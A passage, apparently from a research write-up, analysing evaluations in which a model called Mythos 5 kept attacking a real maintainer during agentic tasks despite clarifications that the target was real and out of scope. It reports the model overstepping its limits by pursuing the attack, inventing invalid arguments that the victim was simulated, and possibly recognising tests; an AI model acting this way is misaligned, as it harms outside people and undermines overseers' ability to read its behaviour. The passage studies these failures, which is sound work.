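The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued in every run, where continuing included attempting or preparing an attack. But when the researchers stopped the task and asked about the attack, about four clarifications were enough for the model to say, more than half the time, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

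The researchers then added a section saying that the accounts were real and out of scope, and that the model must not attack them. With this section and the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs.

### What the replays rule out

The replays weaken the explanation that Mythos 5 would have left the maintainer alone if someone had told it the truth, but they don't show that it believed what it was told. The clarifications appeared in its own notes, next to a plan that still listed further steps of the attack, and in one published excerpt it dwells on the contradiction. It might have carried on because it trusted the plan more than the clarifications. It might also have suspected, correctly, that the replay was a simulation, although only 9% of runs showed it considering whether its tool results were simulated.

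The model's answers to direct questions suggest it could accept the clarifications, but asking whether an attack would hurt someone also draws its attention to that possibility. Smith and colleagues met the same difficulty when a new prompt seemed to change what a model believed. The wording of the question mattered here too. Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often continued the attack in circumstances where their answers indicated it would harm a real person. When they were asked whether the maintainer was real, there was little or no gap between their answers and their actions.

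Mythos 5 may also have had the information without using it, like the route-finder that never opens the file of opening hours. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained explicit reasoning about harm. A system that never considers the harm can take the same actions as one that considers it and goes ahead.

Explicitly prohibiting the attack reduced the apparent misconduct from all 25 runs to 3. This is hard to reconcile with a goal of harming the maintainer, or with an inability to abandon a plan once begun. The model may have been trying to finish its task by any route that nobody had forbidden. Or it may have cared whether the maintainer was real and found the new section more convincing than the earlier clarifications, since that section repeated the facts along with the prohibition. Separating these explanations would require a version that forbids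 the attack without saying anything about who the maintainer is. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such limits would often come in the prompt, where the model might have followed them more reliably.

Good behaviour is no easier to interpret than bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. But when GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than harm or scope, so it might have gone further with more skill. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. The researchers therefore can't say whether the newer models have better goals or are better at recognising a test.

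### Beliefs that depend on the goal

Correcting an agent's beliefs can distinguish a false belief from a wrong goal only if the goal doesn't influence what the agent believes. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often said no and gave bad reasons. In about 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution and that the maintainer must therefore be part of the exercise, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution.

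Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The count may be slightly biased, because the researchers knew that the maintainer was real and may have been less critical of arguments for that conclusion. But Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model they tested, including weaker models from the same company.

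In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the longer the attack went on, the more often Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated. A second model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in those runs and judged that the new evidence linked the maintainer to the exercise in only one of 25 runs and counted against a link in 18.

The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion allows a task to go ahead. They describe their evidence as indirect, because they know little about how the models were trained. If they are right, Mythos 5 had a false belief partly because of what it was trying to do. The question of what it would do with true beliefs then has no single answer, because pursuing the task could lead it back to false ones.
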